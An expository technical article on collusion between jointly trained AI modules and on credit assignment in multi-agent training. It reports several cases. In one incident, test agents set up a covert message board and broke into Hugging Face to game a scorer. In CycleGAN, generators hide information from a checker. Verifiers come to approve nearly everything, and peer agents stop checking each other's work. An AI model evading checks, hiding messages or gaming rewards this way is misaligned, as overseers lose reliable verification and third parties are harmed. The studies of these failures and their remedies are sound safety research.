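A private code between modules may simply help them with their task. It becomes a safety problem when the modules use it, or anything else they have in common, to get past a check. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the word "collusion" for unwanted cooperation between AI systems. It points out that several approaches to safe AI, including adversarial training and schemes in which some models help supervise others, rely on the systems not cooperating.

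### A definition for modules

Collusion ordinarily means that two or more parties secretly cooperate at the expense of others, as when firms agree to keep prices high. Parts of this idea are hard to apply to modules. Attributing intent to a simple program may make little sense, and people usually distinguish explicit from tacit collusion by whether the parties communicate, which can be unclear for AI systems.

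Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, discuss an earlier definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, in which agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. They object that this requires intention, and that there may be no victim. Their example is an incident from July 2026, which Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, summarise. Agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, turned a package repository into a message board and coordinated a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. They were trying to make the test's scorer pass tasks that had no solution. Rose and colleagues argue that this left no agent worse off. (Hugging Face was worse off, but it was not one of the agents.)

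Their own definition focuses on what the agents do and requires them to communicate, explicitly or implicitly. That requirement doesn't suit jointly trained modules. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through messages. Joint training is a common cause, so it can correlate the modules' decisions without any communication between them.

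For jointly trained modules, it is more useful to define collusion as raising their training or task reward together by defeating a check that one was supposed to place on the other, or that a third party places on both. This definition doesn't require intent, agreement or a victim. It covers the Hugging Face incident because the scorer was a check on all the agents.

Modules that cooperate without colluding also raise their reward together, but the checks on them still work. Cooperation and collusion can look alike from the outside. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) audits teams of language models with a judge that rates their shared messages from 0 to 5, where a 2 means "Mild coordination that could be normal cooperation". An analyst can learn more by giving the check something it should reject and seeing whether it still rejects it.

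When one module exploits another's errors, only the exploiting module gains. A GAN's generator benefits from images that the discriminator wrongly accepts, but accepting them increases the discriminator's loss, and its next updates make the same exploit less effective. In collusion, updates to the module that should check the other preserve the weakness or make it worse.

An objective can also be badly specified while every check works as its designer intended. If the tests for a program omit a case, a generator can earn reward for a program that fails in that case, even though every module is still doing its job. This problem isn't sharply separate from collusion, because training leads to collusion only if the objective rewards it, so all the cases below also involve a flawed objective. Collusion is the narrower problem in which the system had a check that should have caught the fault,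 and the modules gained by disabling it.

### Whether one agent can collude with itself

The definition refers to modules, so it applies however many agents the modules make up. But "collusion" suggests at least two parties, and a generator and verifier that share weights may count as only one.

Antitrust law faces a similar question about companies. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits conspiracies in restraint of trade, which require separate parties. In *Copperweld* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other, because they have "a complete unity of interest". Their conduct remained subject to other rules, including the Sherman Act's section on monopolies. A lower court later treated the whole National Football League as a single entity, but the Supreme Court disagreed in *American Needle* (2010). It held that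 the test is whether an agreement joins "separate economic actors pursuing separate economic interests", whatever their legal form. By that standard, the model that Singh and colleagues trained as both generator and verifier is a hard case, since it has one set of weights but two different rewards.

Singh and colleagues call the same problem both collusion and reward hacking, and the choice of name affects how developers respond. A developer who thinks of it as collusion will probably separate the modules, replace one of them or restrict what they can send each other, while one who thinks of it as reward hacking will change the reward. Under either name, the person who relies on the system gets an answer that no working check has covered, and a wrong answer does the same damage. Counting the modules as one agent therefore suggests a different remedy, which experiments would have to test,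 but doesn't remove the harm.

### A hidden signal between two generators

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that two jointly trained modules with separate parameters were passing information through images that looked normal. CycleGAN translates between two types of image without matching pairs to learn from. In this experiment, the training data were about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One generator, F, turned photographs into maps, and the other, G, turned maps into photographs. Each type of image had its own discriminator. In addition, translating an image there and back was supposed to restore it, so both generators trained on a reconstruction loss:

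‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph and y is a map. In the first term, the gradient passes through G to F and updates both, so this is end-to-end coupling. The loss was meant to make F keep the content of the photograph visible in the map.

G's reconstructions included details that seemed to be missing from the generated maps. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed that area as plain grey, yet G restored the dots exactly. Maps don't normally record such details, so many different photographs correspond to the same map. When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of the generated map, a fine pattern appeared in areas that had looked uniform.

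To find out what G relied on, they added random noise z to the generated maps and measured the average change in the reconstruction over 50 photographs:

V = E‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖₁

The damage was already close to its maximum when the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, or three brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, which is too little for people to notice. Saving the map as a JPEG file, which discards some fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels did little damage, even though it affected the large shapes that people recognise as the map. G was therefore reconstructing the photograph mostly from the faint pattern.

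In another test, the researchers edited a tree into a photograph at two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, both trees appeared in the reconstruction. The code was regular enough that changes to the same map could be combined, but adding one of them to the map of a different photograph did not always produce a tree.

This fits the definition of collusion. The generated maps contained a pattern that real maps lack, so the map discriminator should have rejected them. Both generators gained because they shared the reconstruction loss.

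An alternative explanation would be that F exploited G. Even with G fixed, Chu and colleagues could invisibly change almost any map so that G produced a photograph of their choice. But the change needed became smaller as training went on. G's own updates were making it more sensitive to hidden signals, and the researchers describe G as "cooperating in this attack".

If F and G count as one agent, the finding is less surprising. The pair is a single network that stores a photograph and reconstructs it, and the map is one of its internal layers. That description is accurate, but it doesn't help anyone who publishes the map believing it no longer contains the photograph.

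The reconstruction loss required more information than an ordinary map contains. Chu and colleagues proposed giving the map a fourth image channel to hold the extra information, so that F would not need to hide it, but they had not yet tested this. They also warned that any loss computed through a chain of networks may lead one network to exploit another's sensitivity to invisible changes.

### One model that writes and judges

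Shared parameters couple modules more tightly than a shared loss does. Singh and colleagues describe two ways that training one model to both write and judge programs can go wrong, and only one involves both roles.

In the "safe bet collapse", the verifier gives every program a middling score. If the reward simply falls with the distance from the true value, a score of 0.5 always earns half the maximum. A verifier that commits itself and is right more than half the time would earn more on average, so hedging should be advantageous mainly while the model can hardly judge programs at all. The generator gains nothing from the hedging, so the problem is a badly specified reward for one module. The rule that scores must fall within 0.2 of the true value removes the reward for hedging.

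The "empty solution loop" needs both of the model's roles, generator and verifier. If the generator writes empty programs, the verifier can easily tell that they are wrong and gets its full reward. Suppose the verifier gives only extreme scores and judges 70% of serious attempts correctly, so its average reward on them is 0.7. For two empty programs, its reward is 1. If a serious attempt passes its tests with probability p and the two roles' rewards have equal weight, the model receives p + 0.7 from serious attempts and 0 + 1 from empty ones. On problems it solves less than 30% of the time, the model would get more reward from writing empty programs.

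This is an unusual form of collusion because every verdict is correct. The verifier was supposed to tell good programs from bad ones, but the generator produces only bad ones, so there is nothing to tell apart. The remedy is to train the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct program. In the example, this reduces the reward for two empty programs from 1 to 0.

How readily a model would enter the loop is uncertain. When the verifier is rewarded, the usual policy gradient reinforces the text of the verdict. It does not directly reinforce the writing of empty programs, because the programs are only part of the verifier's prompt. The generator would have to get worse as a side effect of changes to the shared weights. Singh and colleagues say that the generator "may" collapse, and their main comparisons do not include a run without the pairing rule.

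With both safeguards in place, joint training improved the model's programs, as the first section described. Linking the roles more closely also produced a better verifier. One verifier trained on programs the model was currently writing, and another on programs the original model had written beforehand. When they chose among candidate programs, the first gave better results on every benchmark. In both cases, though, the rewards ultimately depended on running the programs against tests, and neither role could change what the tests accepted.

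### When the model's own verdict is the reward

Dash and colleagues removed that outside reference. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to follow instructions such as "Write exactly three bullet points about Paris". A checklist split each instruction into yes-or-no questions, which the same model answered about its own responses. Its reward increased with the share it answered "yes".

Without further safeguards, the model's score on IFEval, a benchmark that uses simple rules to check whether a model followed instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues call this failure "always-yes collapse" because the verifier comes to approve nearly everything.

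A small calculation shows why leniency pays. Let g be the share of good answers, a the probability that the verifier accepts a good answer, and b the probability that it accepts a bad one. The measured reward is

R = g·a + (1 − g)·b

| Situation | Good answers | Acceptance of good answers | Acceptance of bad answers | Measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| Better answers | 70% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 |
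| More lenient verifier | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Perfect answers, original verifier | 100% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Original answers, verifier accepts everything | 60% | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A moderate increase in leniency raises the reward more than a ten-percentage-point increase in good answers does. Leniency also reinforces itself, because it reduces the reward for turning a bad answer into a good one. That reward is a − b, which falls from 0.6 at the start to 0.4 once the verifier accepts half of the bad answers, and to zero when it accepts everything.

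Dash and colleagues give two reasons why a shared model is prone to this. The one they call gradient coupling follows from differentiating the expected reward. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and R(y) the score that the same model assigns to it. Then

∇E[R] = E[R(y) · ∇log π(y)] + E[∇R(y)]

The first term makes highly scored answers more likely. The second raises the scores of answers the model already gives, and exists only because the verifier has the same parameters as the generator. A procedure that treats each score as a fixed number computes only the first term, but its updates still change the verifier as a side effect. We cannot tell from the falling benchmark score which of these happened.

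The other reason is correlated priors. A model is most likely to overrate the answers it is most likely to produce, so a verifier that does well on answers from other sources may do badly on its own. In an example from Singh and colleagues that involved no joint training, a model wrote sixteen programs for one problem and then rated them one at a time. It gave twelve of them the top score, though only four were correct.

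Correlated priors alone do not explain the decline. When the initial model served as a frozen verifier, the trained model's score was still 73.8% after 200 steps. The verifier was too weak to improve the generator, but it did not make the generator worse because its standards could not change.

Dash and colleagues stabilised the shared model with four measures:

- The verifier answers each question several times, which makes the reward less noisy.
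- It also trains on "gold" examples, whose correct labels are known in advance.
- It trains on replayed answers from the current generator. If at least 75% of the verifier's votes on a question were "yes", the label is "yes", and if at most 37.5% were, the label is "no".
- A penalty lowers the rate of "yes" votes on answers that received some approval but failed the checklist as a whole.

| Training | IFEval score after 100 steps |
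|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 73.89% |
| Gold examples, 3 votes, strong penalty | 74.77% |
| Gold examples, 3 votes, weak penalty | 75.56% |
| Gold examples and replay, 3 votes | 76.27% |
| Gold examples and replay, 8 votes | 77.02% |

These are separate runs from the same starting point, so the 77.02% does not mean the collapsed model recovered. They also ended after 100 steps, whereas the run without safeguards lasted 400, so they do not show that the stabilised model would stay stable beyond 100 steps.

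The four measures differ in how much they depend on a sound verifier. The replay labels and the penalty both use the verifier's votes. If the verifier already approved everything, replay would label every answer "yes", and the penalty would never apply because no answer would fail the checklist. Only the gold examples would still contradict the verifier, because only their labels come from outside the model.

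### Peer checking without joint training

Agents can also stop checking each other while their weights stay fixed. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) showed this in a game where two copies of a language model work side by side for ten episodes. In each episode, both agents complete a task, exchange short messages, and accept or reject the other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received the complete log of the other's work. Logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but the messages can hold only about 1,000 in total, so the agents must reject.

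Luo and colleagues report that none of the ten models accepted unchecked work at first, but the agents came to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of trajectories. The researchers attribute this to accurate feedback. After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the facts, and each correct verdict earns 10 points. If the other agent's work is correct with probability p, accepting it unchecked earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). In this game p is about 0.87, so accepting the work earns an average of 8.7 points, while rejecting it, as the rule requires, earns 1.3.

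The agents remember the feedback and write private notes about it. By the fourth episode, one agent had written, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and then accepted. In the published Qwen3.6 trajectories, 98 of 100 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without a log. The weights are frozen, so all the adaptation happens in this growing text. An analyst who assumes that such a system cannot adapt would miss it.

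Whether this counts as collusion is debatable. Each agent does better by accepting whatever the other does, so they don't need to make an agreement. The rule they faced also made it impossible to approve good work. But the definition applies, because both agents gain when both accept, and they gain by dropping the check each was supposed to place on the other. A definition that required an agreement would exclude most of these cases, even though the work in them still goes unchecked.

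#### Rewarding the evidence

An obvious remedy is to penalise the acceptance of faulty work. Luo and colleagues show that the penalty would have to depend on how good the agents are. Let a correct verdict earn 1, a wrong rejection −1, and a wrong acceptance −(1 + λ), where λ is the extra penalty. Accepting without evidence still pays as long as

λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

With p at 0.87, the penalty has to exceed about 11. If the agents improved to 0.95, it would have to exceed 36.

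Their training method, PROVE, instead rewards a verdict according to the evidence behind it. A program outside the agents' control compares the messages with the original log to check whether the log arrived. Each call to the model then gets a reward for the result it affects.

| Model call | Training reward |
|---|---|
| Verdict after the complete log arrived | +1 if correct, −1 if wrong |
| Verdict without the complete log | 0 for rejecting, −1 for accepting |
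| Message | The average of both agents' verdict rewards in that episode |
| Private note | The reward for the agent's verdict in the next episode |
| Work on the agent's own task | +1 if the answer is correct, −1 if not |

Without the log, rejecting is now better for every value of p. But a correct verdict based on the log earns more than refusing to look at it, so rejecting everything is not the best policy either. The method compares each call with the same call in other runs of the same task sequence. An unsupported acceptance therefore lowers the agent's advantage for that call, even in a run that otherwise went well.

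Training rewards the agent's own work because the same weights do both the work and the reviewing. After four updates without this reward, the model solved 80.8% of its tasks, compared with 86.7% with it. Collusion was also higher, at 25.0% compared with 8.3%.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each. During training, the agents still received the original, misleading feedback. In ten-episode games on new task sequences, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. Task success barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. When the log could fit into the messages and arrived, the trained model accepted as often as before, so it had not simply learned to reject.

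A pair of trained agents might behave well only because neither prompts the other to misbehave. The researchers tested this by pairing a trained agent with an untrained one.

| Reviewer | Partner | Verdicts that accept without the log |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 72.5% |
| Trained | Untrained | 8.5% |
| Untrained | Trained | 69.0% |
| Trained | Trained | 5.5% |

Each agent's behavior depended little on its partner. The trained agent followed the rule even when paired with one that broke it, and the untrained agent kept breaking the rule even when paired with one that followed it. The apparent joint arrangement was largely two agents responding separately to the same incentive. This is good news for a deployed system, because one reliable reviewer is enough to stop mutual acceptance, though not to improve its partner. These results come from one game with one kind of rule, and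 the method needs a rule whose evidence a program can verify.

### Whether coupling is necessary or sufficient

The peer-checking game shows that agents can collude without any gradient passing between them. But the two agents in each pair had the same weights, which might explain their collusion. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested pairs of different models in a shorter version of the game. In 38 of 90 runs, two agents with no shared history accepted each other's unchecked work at least twice within five episodes. When one agent had already learned to collude with an earlier partner, this happened in 69 of 90 runs. Collusion therefore requires neither shared weights nor joint training, although the models may have similar habits from similar training data.

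Joint training isn't sufficient for collusion either. Singh and colleagues trained both roles in one model and got better programs. Luo and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a single set of weights that played both sides, which is about as close a coupling as modules can have, and the training nearly eliminated collusion. In both studies, the reward depended on something the modules could not alter, such as program tests or a comparison with the original log. The model that Dash and colleagues trained without safeguards got its reward from its own verdicts. That makes coupling dangerous, because an update can raise the reward by changing the standard of judgement.

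An impossible demand can produce collusion with or without coupling. CycleGAN's generators had to preserve details that a map cannot show, and the peer-checking agents had to send logs that exceeded the message limit. To test whether removing the limit would help, Cahyono lifted it for pairs that were already colluding and made one agent's work faulty. With the complete log available, the reviewing agents accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases for two of the models and in 2 of 45 for the third. This gives some support to the proposal for a fourth image channel in CycleGAN, though a hidden code that G has already learned to use might not disappear as easily.

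Coupling has a clearer effect on which remedies work. Earlier work that Cahyono cites found that pricing programs that learn by trial and error stop colluding when they meet a new rival, because training fitted each one to its partner, so replacing one of them is a sensible response. Replacing a language-model agent, however, worked only when accepting work earned no reward. Even then, the agent that stayed went on accepting unchecked work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model.

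Ending the reward did not stop established pairs from colluding. After a notice that rewards had ended, they still accepted each other's unchecked work in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes for the three models. Erasing both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended the collusion in every case. Erasing memories would not help when joint training has made a verifier lenient, because the leniency is then in the weights. The developers have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

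## Credit assignment under each way of counting

Developers who find that a verifier has become lenient have to retrain it, and the right training signal depends on whether they count the system as one agent or several. If it is one agent, the return (the total reward for a run) can train every part of it. If there are several agents, each needs a measure of its own contribution, because the return also depends on what the others did.

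### How one return trains several modules

When the loss is differentiable, the chain rule divides the credit exactly. In the two-module example from the first section, module A's update contains the factor ∂v/∂u, the effect of A's message on B's output. If B ignores the message, this factor is zero, so A's parameters don't change, however good or bad the result.

Reinforcement learning divides the credit only on average. Suppose a planner chooses p and an executor then chooses e. The probability of the pair is π₁(p)·π₂(e | p), and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the policy gradient for a run with return R is

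R · ∇log π₁(p) + R · ∇log π₂(e | p)

Both terms have the same factor R, so if the executor does well, the update raises the probability of whatever the planner did, whether or not it helped. Over many runs, these chance effects average out. The formula is the same whether we call the pair one agent with two sets of parameters or two agents with a common reward. The count matters once a developer replaces the common R with a separate signal for each module.

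The classic separate signal is the difference reward. It compares the team's reward with what the team would have received if one module had taken a default action instead:

Dᵢ = r(u) − r(u₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Here u is the joint action, u₋ᵢ is what the other modules did, and cᵢ is the default for module i. The second term doesn't depend on what module i did, so any action that raises Dᵢ also raises the team's reward.

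A 1999 experiment in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* illustrates how much the noise in a common reward can slow learning. Simulated agents each chose one night of the week to visit a bar, and the team's reward depended on the attendance. When only one night counted, agents given the team reward took 1,250 weeks to learn the best pattern, 5 times as long as with a difference reward. When all seven nights counted equally, they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with a difference reward.

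Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out two practical problems with difference rewards. Each module needs its own extra simulation, and it is often unclear what the default action should be. Their method, COMA, uses a central critic Q instead, which predicts the team's return from the state s and everyone's actions:

Aᵢ = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(u′) · Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, u′))

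The sum, called the counterfactual baseline, runs over every action u′ that module i could have taken, weighting each by its probability under the module's policy πᵢ. The advantage Aᵢ is positive if the module did better than it usually would have in that situation. Like the baselines described earlier, this baseline reduces noise without biasing the gradient. In small StarCraft battles where each unit had a narrow field of view, COMA did significantly better than other multi-agent actor-critic methods.

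### A planner and an executor

A small example shows how the signals differ. The planner either writes a plan or hands over a blank page, and the executor either works or idles. The team's rewards are as follows.

| | Executor works | Executor idles |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 10 | 2 |
| Blank page | 6 | 0 |

The executor can do much of the task without a plan, and a plan brings a small reward even if the executor doesn't carry it out. Suppose each module currently takes each of its two actions half the time, so the average reward is 4.5. The difference rewards below use a blank page as the planner's default and idling as the executor's.

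| Run | Shared signal (reward minus 4.5) | Planner, difference reward | Planner, COMA | Executor, difference reward | Executor, COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, works | +5.5 | 4 | +2 | 8 | +4 |
| Blank page, works | +1.5 | 0 | −2 | 6 | +3 |
| Plan, idles | −2.5 | 2 | +1 | 0 | −4 |
| Blank page, idles | −4.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −3 |

In the second run the planner left its page blank, but the shared signal is positive, so the update makes blank pages more likely. The difference reward gives the planner 0. COMA gives it −2, because with the executor working, the planner's two options would have earned 10 and 6, which average 8, and it chose the option that earned 6. In the third run the shared signal penalises the planner even though it did its job.

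Averaged over the executor's behaviour, a plan scores 3 points more than a blank page under all three signals, so the shared return is correct on average. But it is noisy. For a planner that writes a plan, it varies between +5.5 and −2.5, while COMA's signal varies only between +2 and +1. With two modules and two options each, this noise would soon average out. A long chain of language-model calls may need far more runs than is practical.

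Difference rewards don't divide the team's reward into shares, either. In the first run they add up to 12, although the team received only 10, because the plan is worth more when the executor works and both modules get credit for that extra value.

### What a counterfactual needs

The default action determines what counts as contributing nothing. If the planner's default were to write a plan, the planner would earn 6 − 10 = −4 instead of 0 for leaving the page blank in the second run. It would learn the same thing, but an analyst who read the numbers as contributions would call the idle planner harmful.

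In teams of language models, developers often assign credit to an agent by comparing the team's result with the result when that agent is missing. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses this comparison to discourage free-riding. The comparison doesn't work for the agent that writes the final answer, because without that agent there is no answer to score, so it learns from a different signal.

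Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trace Is the State* that removing an agent also changes what the later agents read. An executor that has always received a plan may fail on an empty one simply because the input is unfamiliar. They prove a limit on how similar the two situations can be, and note that more runs do not shrink the resulting bias. The bias is the same for every message the agent might have written at that point, so it doesn't affect which message ranks best, but it does distort comparisons between agents.

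Their method, C3, keeps the agent and replaces its message. It goes back to the point where the agent wrote the message, samples several alternatives from the agent's current policy, and lets the rest of the team finish the run from each. A message's credit is its average return minus the average return of the other alternatives. This is exact apart from sampling noise, provided the record of the run contains everything that affects what happens next. The guarantee fails if, say, an agent has changed an external website that nobody can reset. When used to train a two-agent team, C3 beat the stronger of two baselines by 8.28 percentage points on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

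COMA holds the other modules' actions fixed, which makes sense if all the modules act at once. But an executor that reads the plan would have acted differently on another plan, so pairing a new plan with the old actions describes a run that could never happen. C3 instead holds the executor's policy fixed and lets its actions change with the plan.

Neither method allows for the partner learning, which is a serious limitation for modules that have adapted to each other. In the coordination game from Jørgensen and colleagues, two players who have settled on the worse outcome get 1 each, and if only one switches, both get 0. Switching therefore has a credit of −1, so counterfactual credit keeps both players at the worse outcome.

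Counterfactual credit also can't get communication started. As long as a receiver acts the same way whatever message arrives, replacing a message changes nothing, so every message gets zero credit. DIAL can start learning to communicate only because an untrained receiver's value estimates usually depend slightly on the message even when its actions don't. If the estimates didn't depend on the message, the gradient would be zero too.

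### The critic as the module that assigns credit

COMA relies on its critic for every comparison, so the critic's errors become errors in credit. Chen and colleagues measured how large these errors can be in a two-agent team with fixed policies. As a reference, they ranked alternative messages by averaging the results of 16 continuations of each. A critic trained on the same data as C3 produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.29 with the reference. C3's ranking, which used four continuations per message, had a correlation of 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two such reference rankings.

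#### When the actor finds the critic's errors

Errors in the critic do more damage when the actor learns to choose actions that raise the critic's estimate, because this favors actions whose value the critic overestimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 1, and the critic's estimate of each is independently too high or too low by 0.2, with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, but the actor picks the action with the higher estimate, which is 1.2 unless both are 0.8. The chosen action therefore has an average estimate of 1.1, although it is worth 1.

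The excess then spreads, because the critic learns the value of each state partly from its own estimate for the next one. If every step adds 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the excess can build up to about 10. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) showed that this happens in actor-critic systems for continuous control, and that it can give arbitrarily bad states high value estimates. A GAN's discriminator gets a higher loss when it mistakes generated samples for real ones, but a critic's loss may not rise when it overestimates, because its inflated estimate of the next state also inflates its training target.

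The 2018 paper's method, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target for both:

y = r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

Here r is the observed reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the actor's next action with a little noise added, which makes it harder for the actor to exploit a narrow peak in the critics' estimates. *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) explains that the actor learns from only the first critic and updates less often than the critics do. It also applies the two-critic idea to the central critics used in multi-agent training.

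In the example above, suppose the second critic makes errors of the same size, independently of the first. The lower of the two estimates for the chosen action then averages 0.95, so the method turns an overestimate into a slight underestimate. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) addresses this underestimation.

Overestimation can be described as the actor exploiting the critic's errors, if the two count as separate agents, or as a single agent making over-optimistic forecasts, if they count as one. The two-agent description points more directly to TD3's remedy, which is to add a second critic whose errors the actor isn't trained to exploit.

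#### Shared and separate representations

When an actor and a critic share their lower layers, the critic's training also affects what information the actor can use. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* measured the effect of giving each its own network. The researchers trained PPO, a standard actor-critic method, on 16 video games with many levels each. The table gives the change in four kinds of information relative to a shared network.

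| What the representation reveals | Actor's own network | Critic's own network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one moment to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments were consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The paper explains the split with the example of an inspector on an assembly line who accepts or rejects each part. Accepting a defective part ends the episode. The actor only needs information about whether the current part is good. The critic needs to predict the remaining reward, which depends on how many parts are left. An actor given only the information an ideal critic needs could not tell good parts from bad ones, and its best policy would be to reject everything.

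Separate networks also did better than a shared network with four times as many parameters, so the benefit doesn't come from size alone.

Separating the modules didn't make them independent, though. The actor's network came to carry 37% more information about value, even though no gradient for predicting value reached it. The actor extracted nearly the same fraction of this information from its observations as before, but the observations contained more of it. This supports the explanation that the critic had steered the actor towards situations with more information about value. The critic's influence on data collection generally made performance worse.

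The rule that a baseline does not bias the actor still holds, but PPO's critic is more than a baseline because the advantage estimates normally also use its predictions of later reward. The experiments covered only methods that learn from data collected by the current policy.

### Language models trained alone or as a team

For language models, choosing between one agent and several is a practical training decision. In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, Su and Wu (2026) compare how many examples each option needs. They split an answer into K segments, and either one model writes them all or K specialised models write one each. The reward is the average of K separate scores.

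If each score depends only on its own segment, the hardest segment determines how much data the team needs. With K equal segments and models, the team's bound is about 1/K of the single model's. If the scores also depend on earlier segments, early errors affect later ones, and the bound gains a factor of K². The team then keeps its advantage only if

K² · Σdᵢ / d ≲ 1

where dᵢ is the number of trainable parameters in model i and d is the number in the single model. Three specialists would together need no more than about a ninth of the single model's parameters.

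These are upper bounds on the data needed, so comparing them doesn't prove that either option needs more. The experiments were consistent with the comparison, though. On school mathematics problems, a team learned faster when the task was several unrelated questions joined together, and a single model learned faster when the task had a thinking stage followed by a solving stage. Su and Wu also assume that the reward already comes in separate parts, so their theory doesn't cover how to divide a common return.

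Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, trained teams on a common return. Every role received the same reward for a correct final answer. They tested three arrangements:

- a generator whose evaluator can send an answer back for revision
- three voters and an aggregator that combines their answers
- an orchestrator that writes a plan, three workers, and a synthesizer that writes the final answer

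The roles either shared one set of trained weights or had separate sets, each added to the same frozen base model. The table gives, in percentage points, the team's accuracy on mathematics problems minus that of a single model that was trained alone and answered once.

| Team | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and evaluator, separate weights | +8.2 | +7.6 | +8.6 |
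| Orchestrator and workers, separate weights | +4.7 | +5.5 | +1.4 |
| Voters, separate weights | −2.8 | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| Voters, shared weights | −3.1 | −3.4 | −7.2 |

This comparison favours the team, because a team makes several model calls for each problem. Zeng and colleagues therefore also put the model that had trained alone into every role of the same arrangement. Used this way, that model matched or beat the trained voters and the trained orchestrator teams. Only the generator and evaluator with separate weights beat it, on mathematics at all three sizes and on programming at the two smaller ones.

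This need not contradict Su and Wu, even though the generator and evaluator depend on each other more than the voters do, because Su and Wu's models write in a fixed order and never get a second turn. In the revision loop, the evaluator learned to send back answers that had run out of space, and the generator learned to finish its first attempt mainly when the answer was likely to be right. Judging the generator by its first attempts would underrate it, since leaving an attempt unfinished can be the better choice when the evaluator will return it.

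The advantage is smaller than it looks, though. At the two larger sizes, a fixed rule that retried every unfinished answer did about as well as the trained evaluator, and letting the single model write a longer answer closed most of the gap. Each configuration was trained only once.

Zeng and colleagues also examined whether the common reward was holding the voters back. It rewards a voter's wrong answer whenever the other voters make the team's answer correct. But when each voter was scored on its own answer, the voters still performed worse than the model trained alone.

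With shared weights, it mattered more that the training code averages each output's loss over that output's own length. On mathematics, the role with the final say writes short outputs, so it received well over an equal share of the gradient, and the roles that solve the problems learned slowly. Reweighting by length made the voters with shared weights learn almost as fast as separate ones, but their accuracy then declined late in training, as it did with separate weights. A developer who treats the roles as one agent therefore still divides credit among them through the choice of how to average the loss, perhaps without noticing.

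#### Freezing the partners

The Kimi Team avoided dividing credit among the agents by training only the orchestrator and freezing its subagents. The team explains that whether the final answer is correct doesn't show whether each subagent worked well. Freezing the subagents also meets the condition for counterfactual credit, because the orchestrator's partners stay the same while it learns.

The orchestrator still needed extra signals. Its reward was

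r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf is success on the task. The first term rewards it for creating subagents, because otherwise it tended to fall back on doing everything itself. That invites a new fault, in which the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the work sensibly, so the second term rewards subtasks that get finished. Training reduces both weights to zero by the end.

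A limit on "critical steps" also discourages pointless division of work. The critical steps in a stage are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If three subagents take 10, 12 and 30 steps and the orchestrator takes one, the stage has 31 critical steps. Dividing the same 52 subagent steps as evenly as possible would reduce the total to 19.

On broad search tasks, the swarm scored 79.0% on a measure that combines completeness and precision, against 72.8% for a single agent. That comparison doesn't test whether joint training would have done worse. The drawback of freezing the subagents is that they can't adapt to the orchestrator, and Zeng and colleagues' revision loop worked because of mutual adaptation. Freezing has not kept the systems small. Zhang notes that the K2.5 report describes up to 100 subagents, and that its successor's product materials describe 300.

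### Finding the module at fault

After a failure, credit assignment means finding the module responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They assume that the later steps adjust correctly, so the decisive error tends to be the planner's mistake even when the executor could have caught it.

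The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 language-model teams. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. When the language model GPT-4o was given the same task, the best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time. In the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in naming the step fell to almost zero.

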